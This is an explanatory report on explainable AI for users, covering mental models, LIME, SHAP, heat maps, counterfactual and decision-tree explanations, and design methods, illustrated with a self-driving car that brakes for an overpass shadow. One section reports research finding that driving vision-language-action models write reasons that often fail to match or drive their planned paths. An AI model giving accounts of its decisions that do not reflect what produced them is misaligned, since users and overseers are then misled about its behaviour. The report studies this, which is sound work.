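# Explaining AI systems to their users: design principles, and why explanations of single decisions may not yield an accurate mental model

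## What is a user's mental model, and what must an explanation do to improve it?

People who use an AI system form an internal picture of how it works and use it to predict what the system will do. Psychologists call this picture a mental model. Designers try to improve it with displays that show what the system is doing now and with explanations of decisions it has already made. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

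Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a clear motorway in bright sun. It brakes hard as it approaches an overpass, then speeds up again a moment later. The passenger saw nothing in the road. She may ask what the car detected, why it braked, and whether it will do so again.

Answering each question requires different information. For "What did it see?", a user needs a record of what the sensors detected and how the software classified it. Perhaps they detected the shadow of the overpass, and the software classified it as a stationary object eighty metres ahead. For "Why did it brake?", the user needs to know how that classification led to braking, for instance that the software brakes for any object it cannot otherwise avoid. For "Will it do so again?", the user needs to know how the software behaves across many shadows, speeds and times of day, which no record of this one event contains.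 A passenger who knows all about the shadow still cannot tell whether the car will brake at every overpass, or only at this one at noon. But a commuter who has felt the car brake here on every sunny day for a month can predict the next time quite well without knowing what the sensors detected.

Drivers do face this problem. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began a preliminary evaluation of about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that cars had braked unexpectedly at highway speed with driver-assistance features on (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (BASENOR, 2026) reports that the agency has since closed the case, and that its review identified Tesla's 2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone as a likely contributing factor. This is a weak source, a post on a vendor's blog. If it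 is right, the change helps explain why cars across the fleet braked, but knowing about it does little to help a driver predict where her own car will brake next.

### What a mental model is

*Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) describes how people understand the devices they use, from calculators and text editors to aircraft. According to Norman, people build their mental models by interacting with a system, and the models "need not be technically accurate" as long as they work. Their purpose is to help people understand and anticipate what the system does, so people must be able to "run" a model in their heads by imagining a situation and predicting what will happen.

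Norman also introduced a notation in which *t* is the system itself. Engineers and teachers devise a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which they intend to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has her own mental model, *M(t)*, and a researcher studying her can only form a conception of that model, *C(M(t))*. In the example, *C(t)* is the engineers' account of how the car detects objects and brakes, *M(t)* might be the passenger's hunch that the car dislikes bridges, and *C(M(t))* is whatever a psychologist infers from her answers and behaviour. An explanation takes material from *C(t)*, or from measurements of *t*, and is meant to change *M(t)*. Nobody can inspect *M(t)* directly, so every finding about whether an explanation worked rests on an inference. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) notes that users may be unable to tell a researcher everything they understand, or to tell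 it well, so asking them is not enough.

Norman found that people's mental models were patchy. People forgot details, confused similar devices, and preferred one crude rule to several exact ones. His calculator users pressed the clear button repeatedly before each new problem, although only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. The habit took a few extra keystrokes, but it meant they didn't have to remember which machine needed what. A passenger who learns about the shadow may similarly settle on "it brakes at bridges", which is less accurate than what she heard but much easier to remember.

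Philip Johnson-Laird used the term differently in his book *Mental Models*, also from 1983. According to the research site *What are mental models?*, he argued that the mind builds models from perception, imagination, knowledge, memory and what people hear or read. Each model represents one possibility and has the same structure as what it represents, as an architect's blueprint does. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people anticipate events with "small-scale models" of reality. In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, Gentner (2002) distinguishes the two traditions by how long the models last. Johnson-Laird's models are temporary and built for the reasoning task at hand, whereas the tradition Norman belongs to studies lasting knowledge of a domain.

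When the passenger hears that the car mistook a shadow for an obstacle, she can correctly understand what happened at this overpass, but her lasting picture of the car may not change. Gentner describes a finding that supports this worry. Beginners often hold several accounts that are each coherent but contradict one another, because each is tied to the example in which they learned it. Many novices explained a towel drying in the sun and a puddle evaporating in quite different ways, and saw no connection. From here on, "mental model" means the lasting picture.

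Users already have some expectations of an AI system when they first use it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier research in which people based their first predictions of an AI agent on their own abilities. For example, a passenger who would never brake for a shadow has no reason at first to expect a self-driving car to do so.

### Knowing how a system works and knowing what it will do

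Research on human-computer interaction distinguishes functional mental models from structural ones. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) explains that someone with a functional model knows which tasks a system suits and how to operate it, while someone with a structural model understands how it works and why. The UC Irvine course notes *Mental models* add that functional models work well in everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks down but are hard to acquire from use alone.

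People's beliefs about how a system works inside affect their predictions of what it will do. Gentner recounts Willett Kempton's study of home heating, in which some householders believed that a thermostat worked like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting would make the furnace work harder. In fact, the furnace runs at a constant rate until the house reaches the set temperature. Thermostat records from real homes fitted both the correct belief and the mistaken one. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others turned it far up and down, which wasted fuel. Gentner also describes a 1984 experiment by David Kieras and Susan Bovair, in which participants operated a simulated device more accurately and diagnosed its faults better when they understood how it worked than when they had learned only the procedure.

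Structural knowledge matters most when a system is in an unusual state. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant saw that the coolant was at high pressure, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts away. But the coolant level was dangerously low, and the pressure had risen because the coolant was turning to steam. The operators made the problem worse despite an accurate pressure reading, because they interpreted it using a wrong model of the plant.

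How much a person needs to know about a system's behaviour and its inner workings depends on what she has to do. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know where it may brake without cause and when she should be ready to take over, but she doesn't need to know how its neural network works. A doctor who uses a classifier to flag tumours on scans also mainly needs to know how it will behave, especially which patients and kinds of image it tends to get wrong, because she must decide each time whether to follow it. One or two facts about how it was built can help her do that. For example, if the developers trained it only on scans of adults, she has a reason to doubt its result for a child. A developer needs to understand both the behaviour and the inner workings because her job is to change the system.

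Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, add a group they call "imposed users", people affected by a system they did not choose to use. A driver who ran into the back of the braking car would be one. He may want to know precisely why it braked that time, to dispute who was at fault, and may have no interest in predicting its behaviour.

### Kinds of explanation and related terms

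A single-decision explanation, known in the technical literature as a local explanation, gives the reasons a system produced one particular output. A whole-system, or global, explanation describes how the system behaves across its inputs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) lists this difference among the points that anyone evaluating explanations should consider.

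Timing is a separate matter. A retrospective explanation comes after the decision it explains, whereas other information reaches the user in advance. Scope and timing combine freely, as the braking car shows:

| | In advance | Afterwards (retrospective) |
|---|---|---|
| **One decision** | The screen marks an object ahead and shows that the car is about to brake | A message after the event: "Braked for object in lane" |
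| **Whole system** | The manual warns that the cameras can mistake hard shadows for obstacles | After the event, an app lists the conditions in which this software has braked without cause |

Most doubts about whether explanations improve a user's mental model concern the message in the top right cell, which covers a single event and appears after that event is over.

Transparency, the broader term, means making a system's state, workings or limits available to the people who use it or are affected by it. All four cells of the table are forms of transparency, and so is a published description of the car's software. Liao and Vaughan note that researchers do not agree on a definition. They emphasize whether the information leads people to an appropriate understanding, so a technical file that the passenger cannot read would be of little use to her.

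The car in the example may well be a multi-modal system, one that combines several kinds of input or output. It might take in camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and show pictures on a screen and give spoken alerts. Even what the car detected is then harder to establish, because its inputs can conflict. If the camera image contains a dark shape where the lidar registered open road, the decision to brake depends on how the software weighed the two.

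Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. The passenger has it if she notices a lorry in the next lane, realises it is moving across, and expects the car to slow down. Situation awareness concerns the present scene and goes out of date within seconds, whereas a mental model lasts from trip to trip. The two depend on each other, though, because she needs some model of the car to predict that it will slow down when the lorry moves across.

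Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A passenger with calibrated trust relaxes on the open motorway and pays attention near overpasses in strong sun. One overall level of trust in the car, high or low, would be wrong in one of the two places. Liao and Vaughan call much the same aim appropriate trust, and say that transparency should raise trust where a system deserves it and lower trust where it does not.

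### When a mental model counts as accurate

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems and concluded that use of the concept is fragmented. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), announcing a workshop on the problem, list methods that include interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

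This report therefore calls a mental model accurate if it lets the person predict what the system will do in new cases, including cases where the system fails. This standard follows Norman's view of what mental models are for. It also fits the definition that *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) drew from several fields, in which mental models let people describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict its future states. The passenger's three questions correspond roughly to these three uses, and the standard focuses on prediction.

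The test uses new cases so that a passenger can't pass by remembering the overpass, or by having a mental model that gives right answers for the wrong reason. A passenger who thinks the car brakes at bridges will predict correctly until the first cloudy day, so a fair test has to include cloudy days.

Failures need separate mention because they are rare, so an overall accuracy score can hide a user's inability to predict them. If the car passes under 1,000 overpasses and brakes needlessly at 10 of them, someone who always predicts a smooth ride is right 99% of the time but foresees none of the events that could hurt her. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its user can hope to predict only which kinds of answer are likely and how often they will be wrong.

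Judging a mental model by how well it predicts the system's behavior is a narrower standard than some researchers would like. Liao and Vaughan want a mental model to be complete as well as accurate, and the driver who disputes a collision needs an explanation of what happened even if it doesn't help him predict what the system will do next. Prediction is still a useful standard because the passenger's safety depends on it and because a researcher can check predictions against what the system does.

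Being able to predict a system is also different from feeling informed about it or trusting it. The passenger who reads "Braked for object in lane" may feel informed and trust the car more, but a researcher can't infer from either that she predicts its behavior better. The three can occur in any combination. A passenger who has received no explanation, feels baffled by the car and distrusts it near bridges may still predict its behavior better than any other passenger.

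The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that people tend to overestimate how much they understand, so their feeling of being informed is a poor guide to how much they actually understand. According to Davis and colleagues, explanation became linked to trust because developers wanted the public to accept their systems, and so counted an explanation as good if it made people more willing to follow a recommendation. They object that designing for maximum trust may mislead users about what a system can do. In one experiment they cite, participants predicted that the system would be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. Liao and Vaughan report that studies have repeatedly found people following wrong outputs more often when explanations came with them. One suspected cause, they write, is that people habitually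 take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

To improve a person's mental model, an explanation has to make her expectations about new situations more accurate. It must contain or imply something that holds beyond the case it describes, because one braking event is compatible with several different rules. She must be able to recall it and use it to predict what the car will do at the next overpass. It may also have to replace something she already believes, which is often hard. Gentner reports that students who had learned Newton's laws in physics classes often still believed that a ball released from a circular path keeps curving.

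Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give an example of such a belief about current AI systems. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that their version-control software should ignore. A user may assume that an AI coding agent cannot read those files, and so unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. The agent could correctly explain every edit it made and the user could still hold this false belief, because the edits may have nothing to do with which files the agent can read.

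## How is an explanation of a single decision produced?

An engineer explaining one decision usually has the system's input and output, and can usually run the system again on altered inputs. If a car brakes for the shadow of an overpass, she can paint out the shadow in the recorded camera frame and check whether the software still detects an obstacle. Many explanation methods automate some version of this experiment. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarize the results for the user.

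### A simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works with any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier and read its output. For the braking car, the steps would be:

1. Divide the camera image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies of the image, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
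3. Run the car's software on every copy and record how strongly it detects an obstacle.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the patches present, using only a handful of patches.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

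Here $f$ is the original classifier, $x$ the input to explain, $z$ an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ the list of patches the copy still contains. $D$ measures how different the copy is from the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls as that difference grows, and $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple, in practice by capping the number of patches it uses. The user sees the patches with the largest weights in $g$, which in this case might include the shadow.

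An explanation like this can expose a bad reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the decisions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were atheist posts.

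Ribeiro and colleagues also built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its decisions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The students also saw ten explanations, and the researchers considered a single one too little for judging a whole model. They added a procedure that picks a varied set of cases to show.

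LIME doesn't show how far its simple model holds, so the user doesn't learn whether the same patches would matter in a slightly different scene. It also can't explain causes that don't fit into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro" because of the tint of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express. LIME would have the same problem if the car's software responded to the orange cast of low sun. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure is itself uncertain. For instance, LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same image can produce different weights.

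### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on choices that its designers made by rule of thumb, such as the value of $\sigma$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead derives a way of dividing credit among the inputs from three requirements. The credits must add up to the output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value, which game theorists had devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members, meets all three. They named their version SHAP.

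The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the system's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins that group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average amount that an input adds, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

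Now take two cars that each combine a camera with lidar, and suppose both give the same obstacle a score of 0.9:

| | No sensor | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Both | Credit to each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **System B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With two sensors there are only two orders, so each counts for half. The camera's credit is half of what it adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds when it comes second:

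$$\text{A: } \tfrac12(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.2)=0.4 \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12(0.5-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)=0.4$$

The lidar's credit is the same by symmetry, and in both systems 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.9. But if mud covers the camera, System A's score drops to 0.2, while System B's drops only to 0.5. If both cars brake at scores above 0.4, only the one with System B will brake. A passenger who sees "camera 0.4, lidar 0.4" can't tell which system her car has. The score with one sensor cancels out of the sum, so any value for it would give the same explanation.

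A Shapley explanation shows the user how much each input raised or lowered this output relative to the base value, which is the system's average output when no details of the case are given. It doesn't show what the output would be without one of the inputs, although the amounts can easily be read that way.

The calculation is also slow. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing the exact values is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in general. Software therefore estimates the values, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently.

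### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP can produce one by scoring patches of the image. Many other methods use the neural network's internals. The simplest computes the gradient, which is how much the output score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the decision, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the overpass shadow is highlighted, the software may have reacted to its darkness, its sharp edge or its shape. Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes. If the software is already certain that there is an obstacle, lightening the shadow a little may not change the score. The map will then show almost nothing there, even though removing the shadow would have stopped the car from braking.

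In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) argues that maps of a network's attention suit experts better than passengers, because they give a passenger no clear message, especially when she has to react immediately.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, as in "the car would not have braked if the shadow had been a third lighter". Software produces one by searching for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. Unlike a list of how much each part of the input contributed, a counterfactual predicts what the system would do in a case that did not happen, and anyone with access to the system can check that prediction.

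A counterfactual explanation describes only one change that would have flipped the decision. Many others might have done so, and the search returns the one that is smallest by its own measure. That change may be useless or even misleading to a passenger. In one of Omeiza's examples, a model had rated another road user as a high collision risk, and the counterfactual explanation stated that the risk would be low if that road user were travelling faster than 23.5 metres per second. The statement was true of the model in that scene, and a developer could use it to look for faults, but a passenger might conclude that faster traffic is safer.

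Designers can reduce this problem by choosing in advance some features that the search cannot change. This choice affects the explanation, but the user rarely sees it.

### Sentences from a decision tree

In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) asked an advanced driving instructor to speak his thoughts aloud while driving around London. In three hours of video, with 87 stops and 60 lane changes, he usually announced what he had noticed, including the kind of road user, what it was doing and where it was, and then what he planned to do. The researchers wrote software that produces short sentences of the same kind.

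The software relies on decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of yes-or-no conditions. The researchers trained a random forest, a large collection of such trees, on annotated video frames. Its inputs are the road user that matters most in each nearby lane, the state of the traffic light and the car's next planned move. It predicts whether the car will stop, move, or change lanes to the left or right. To explain a decision, the program then does the following:

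1. It keeps the trees that predicted the chosen action and selects one whose conditions are most typical of the group.
2. It follows that tree's path from the first condition to the conclusion, and merges conditions on the same feature, so that "below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10".
3. It scores the features with a version of SHAP made for trees. It keeps the one with the highest score, together with any that come within 50% of it.
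4. It measures the uncertainty at the end of the path as $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of training examples there that belong to action $i$. If all of them were stops, the result is 0, and if half were stops and half were moves, it is 1.
5. It fills the remaining conditions into a sentence template, for example "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane".

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the program finds the nearest branch that ends in a different action, goes back to the point where the two paths separate, and reverses the condition there. The explanation might then be that the car would have moved if the light had been green.

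A passenger can understand these sentences at once, and an auditor can trace every word back to a condition in the tree. But the tree does not drive the car; Omeiza trained it on a human driver's behaviour and described its explanations as approximate, since nobody can guarantee that such a stand-in matches the system it explains. On test data, the tree predicted the right action 75% of the time. When it is wrong, the sentence explains something the car did not do. In one case, the car changed lanes but the tree predicted moving ahead, so the sentence explained the wrong action. Human judges found the sentences about stopping and moving clearer and more plausible than those about lane changes.

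Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, handled such errors when preparing the explainer for a driving-simulator study with passengers. Their version compares the tree's prediction with the simulator's record of what the car did. If the two differ, it discards the tree's path and writes the sentence from fixed rules and the simulator's data. The passenger then hears about the right action, but the reason comes from the researchers' rules about which objects usually matter rather than from a model of how the car decides.

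### When a system combines several kinds of input

Multi-modal systems make it harder to divide the credit, because their inputs often matter only in combination. In System A, each sensor alone raises the score by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.8. The remaining 0.6 comes from the combination, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two sensors. In System B, the combination adds nothing. An explanation that also reported the effect of the combination would let the user tell the two cars apart, but the user would have one more number to understand. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs whose combined effects might need reporting.

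The independence assumption is also a bigger problem here. To estimate what the camera contributes, the software may combine this scene's lidar reading with camera frames from other scenes and run the system on the result. Some of these mixtures hardly ever occur on a real road, such as a lorry in the camera image and open road in the lidar data. The credits depend partly on how the system handles them.

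Heat maps also don't show when two inputs conflict, or which one prevailed. Suppose the navigation text instructs the car to turn left, but the camera image contains a sign forbidding left turns. One map can highlight the word "left" and another the sign. A sentence can show both the conflict and its outcome, for example "Going straight on because a sign forbids the left turn in the route". This is one attraction of systems that write their explanations in words.

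### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, "the car braked because a pedestrian stood near the kerb" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the car braked for a shadow.

The most direct test uses a system whose workings the researchers already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words to judge any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A simpler method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that LIME works on small, transparent models, but people don't need LIME for those. The same test can't be run on a large neural network, because nobody knows which words LIME should recover.

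In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a test of heat maps that doesn't need such a list. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and redrew the heat maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Some methods passed, but others still produced much the same outline of the object, as an edge detector would. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change when the weights do and still highlight the wrong pixels.

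Researchers have also found that attribution methods can disagree about the same output. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP disagree because LIME, with its usual weights, breaks at least one of the requirements that define the Shapley value. The two-sensor example shows that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In System A, removing the camera from the full system lowers the score by 0.7, and adding it to a system with no sensors raises the score by 0.1. The camera's Shapley value is 0.4. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a user who sees only one of them cannot tell what it measures.

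Agreement between two explanation methods is also weak evidence that they describe a car's decisions accurately. Omeiza checked his explanations of collision risk against Shapley values and found that they largely matched, but he applied both methods to the same tree-based model. The two could agree perfectly and still misdescribe a car that runs on different software.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

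Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a reason and plan a path in the same run. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its cause, and then plans roughly the next six seconds of driving. The text resembles the reasons a chatbot gives for its answers, but here it is followed by a physical movement that researchers can measure in metres.

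The model writes the reason before it plans the path, so the reason could help produce the path, but the design doesn't guarantee this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the component that plans the path draws on everything the language model has stored, including the images, the motion history and the text. It could plan from the images without using the text. NVIDIA tried to link the path to the stated reason by rewarding the model during training when they matched, and reports that this raised consistency by 37% on its own measure.

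In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested the link between written reasoning and planning by training driving models with different information missing. Leaving out the reasoning hardly affected the quality of the planned paths, whereas leaving out the car's speed, past positions and route made them much worse. One model that had neither camera images nor reasoning planned at least as well as a model with everything. This shows that a model can learn to plan without writing reasons, but not whether a model that does write them also uses them.

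That requires changing the reasons inside a finished model. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the scene the same, edited the model's text, and measured how far the planned path moved. For example, they changed a reason for steering left around a truck into one for steering right. Any rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused. For scale, they compared the result with the shift from blanking out the cameras.

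In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by about 16% of the camera effect on average. Changing the text's meaning moved the path by only about 3%, so the content made little difference. Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded more to content, with shifts of 14% to 19%. The largest of those shifts moved the end of the path by about two metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. The text therefore has some influence on where this car goes, although Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between text and path weak.

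Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a more negative result for the same model in *CausalDriveBench*. When they replaced its reasons with contradictory ones, its path did not change at all. But they tried this on only one scene, so the test by Manalu and colleagues, which used 349 driving events, deserves more weight. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car's behaviour. The models that answered best were not the ones that planned the most accurate paths, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have shown up. The specialised driving models tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects, such as a parked car, as causes, so a passenger who reads their reasons may learn to watch for the wrong things.

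Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object named as the reason in a model's text. The new text consistently omitted the object, as it should, but the new path did not always match the new text.

Finally, they checked whether each model's unedited text gave the right direction. When AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The measure may misjudge small manoeuvres, because a car that steers right around a truck and then follows a bend to the left ends up on the left. Even so, AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, although changing the text's meaning barely changes the path. This is probably because the same images and driving instructions shape both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on its text, but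 a passenger can learn almost nothing from that text about whether the car will go left or right.

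## How do designers decide what to explain, to whom and when?

An engineer can produce dozens of true statements about why a car braked at a particular moment, from attributions to counterfactuals. A passenger will take in one or two at most, so designers have to choose which to present. Some advice on how to choose comes from psychologists who study how people explain things to each other, and some comes from trials with AI systems.

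### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and psychology, because he thought AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that people want explanations that are contrastive, selective and fitted to the listener.

An explanation is contrastive if it shows why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the listener expected the "foil". "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both.

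The passenger who asks why her car braked might have any of several foils in mind:

| What she means | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it brake rather than drive on? | It detected an object in the lane. |
| Why did it brake hard rather than gently? | It estimated that the object was only eighty metres away. |
| Why did it brake today, when it didn't yesterday? | The sun is out today, so the overpass casts a hard shadow. |

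All three answers could be true, but only the last gives her a condition to look out for tomorrow.

Contrastive explanations are also easier to produce than full ones, because the explainer only needs to find the difference between two cases. Miller imagines a program that classifies insects and spiders. It can explain why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle by pointing to eight legs instead of six, without mentioning eyes or wings. But people often don't say which alternative they have in mind, so an explanation may use a different one. SHAP, for example, compares each output with the system's average output, which is probably not the comparison the passenger had in mind. One solution is to have users state their expectations. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes an interface in which users enter their own preferences and compare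 them with those behind the computer's recommendation.

Every event has more causes than people want to hear, so they select one or two when they explain it. Miller also found that people prefer causes to probabilities and find a statistic unsatisfying without a cause. But an unsatisfying explanation may still be useful. "This car brakes without cause at one overpass in a hundred" is a poor answer to "why?", but it would help the passenger predict the car's behavior.

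To fit an explanation to the listener, designers need to consider what she already knows and let her ask follow-up questions. For example, a passenger who saw a lorry cut in learns nothing from a message saying that it did.

Most of the experiments behind these principles studied how people reason about everyday events. In one, researchers tracked participants' eyes while they judged whether a collision had caused a ball to go through a gate. The participants looked along the path the ball would have taken without the collision, which suggests that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. The experiment doesn't show that contrastive explanations help people predict what an AI system will do.

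### Soundness and completeness

Designers who follow Miller and select one or two causes leave most of the system out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested what users lose when an explanation omits or simplifies parts of the system. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. "Braked for object in lane" is sound if the software classified the shadow as an object, but it is far from complete.

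The researchers built a music recommender. It found listeners with tastes similar to each participant's, collected other artists they played, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

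They varied soundness by showing a sample of the real trees, one simpler tree that imitated them, or a tree that used a single feature such as loudness. They varied completeness by showing more or fewer of the similar listeners and including or omitting the system's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

| Soundness | Completeness | Mental-model scores |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best |
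| Low | High | Second-best average |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version to do best, because it seemed to balance detail against effort. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. But unsound explanations reduced trust in the system. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the single-feature version, and one of them couldn't understand why its explanations kept listing only loudness.

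Each group had four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this pattern. The scores measured how well people described the recommender, not whether they could predict its next choice. Only the two most complete versions included the flow chart, which explained the whole system. People seldom consulted it, but those who did were more likely to describe the process correctly than those who used any other sheet. The benefit of completeness may therefore have come largely from an overview of the system rather than from extra detail about each song.

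Every participant had a sheet listing all the song features the recommender used, but at some point each of them still thought it had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice.

### Finding out what users already believe

Designers can save space by explaining only what users get wrong. Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, worked out a way to do this during six months with Freeletics, a company whose fitness app sets each user's workouts. Some users thought human coaches wrote their plans, and phoned customer service to ask the coaches for changes. Others crammed two or three days of lighter training into one session, which can cause injury. The team went through five stages:

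1. They established how the system works. In a workshop, the developers described the data that the software uses. It puts each user in one of nine performance classes by comparing her workout times with those of similar users, and it follows a twelve-week cycle that includes breaks for recovery.
2. They found out what users believed. They interviewed 14 users and asked them to draw how the app worked. Most suspected that age, gender and past workout times played some part. None knew that the app used six months of workout times to set their class, and they were unaware of the cycle.
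3. They chose a target mental model, made up of what users already had right and the missing facts most worth adding. Eleven people sorted 19 cards with possible explanations by how interesting and helpful they were. The four favourites were detailed accounts of performance class, training focus, workout times and training cycles.
4. They built two clickable prototypes, which showed a short explanation first and more detail on another screen.
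5. They tested whether users now held the target model. Sixteen people tried one prototype each and answered questions about it. All 16 were right or mostly right about workout times, 15 about the cycle and 14 about performance class.

The facts the team chose describe how the app plans training in general, so they apply from one workout to the next. A user who knows about the cycle can expect light weeks and has a reason not to double up. The study didn't follow users to see whether they stopped doing so. It also had no comparison group, and people answered the questions right after exploring the prototype, so their answers may reflect what they had just read. Wiegand and colleagues later applied the same process to self-driving cars.

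Card sorting has its own weakness, because people may not know which facts would correct their mistakes. Someone who thinks a human coach writes her plan has no reason to be curious about performance classes. Eiband and colleagues allow for this by letting the design team add facts that users did not choose.

### Choosing content by question or by level

A design team can also start from the questions that users ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a question bank, a list of typical questions in nine categories, and matched most of them to techniques that could answer them. For the braking car, the categories might look like this:

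| Category | A passenger's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the developers train it on? | A description of the data |
| Output | What can it do, and what should I do when it warns me? | A guide to its functions |
| Performance | How often does it brake without cause? | Error rates for different conditions |
| How | How does it decide when to brake? | Rules that approximate the whole system |
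| Why | Why did it brake here? | Attributions |
| Why not | Why didn't it drive on? | A counterfactual explanation |
| What if | Would it brake here on a cloudy day? | A rerun with altered input |
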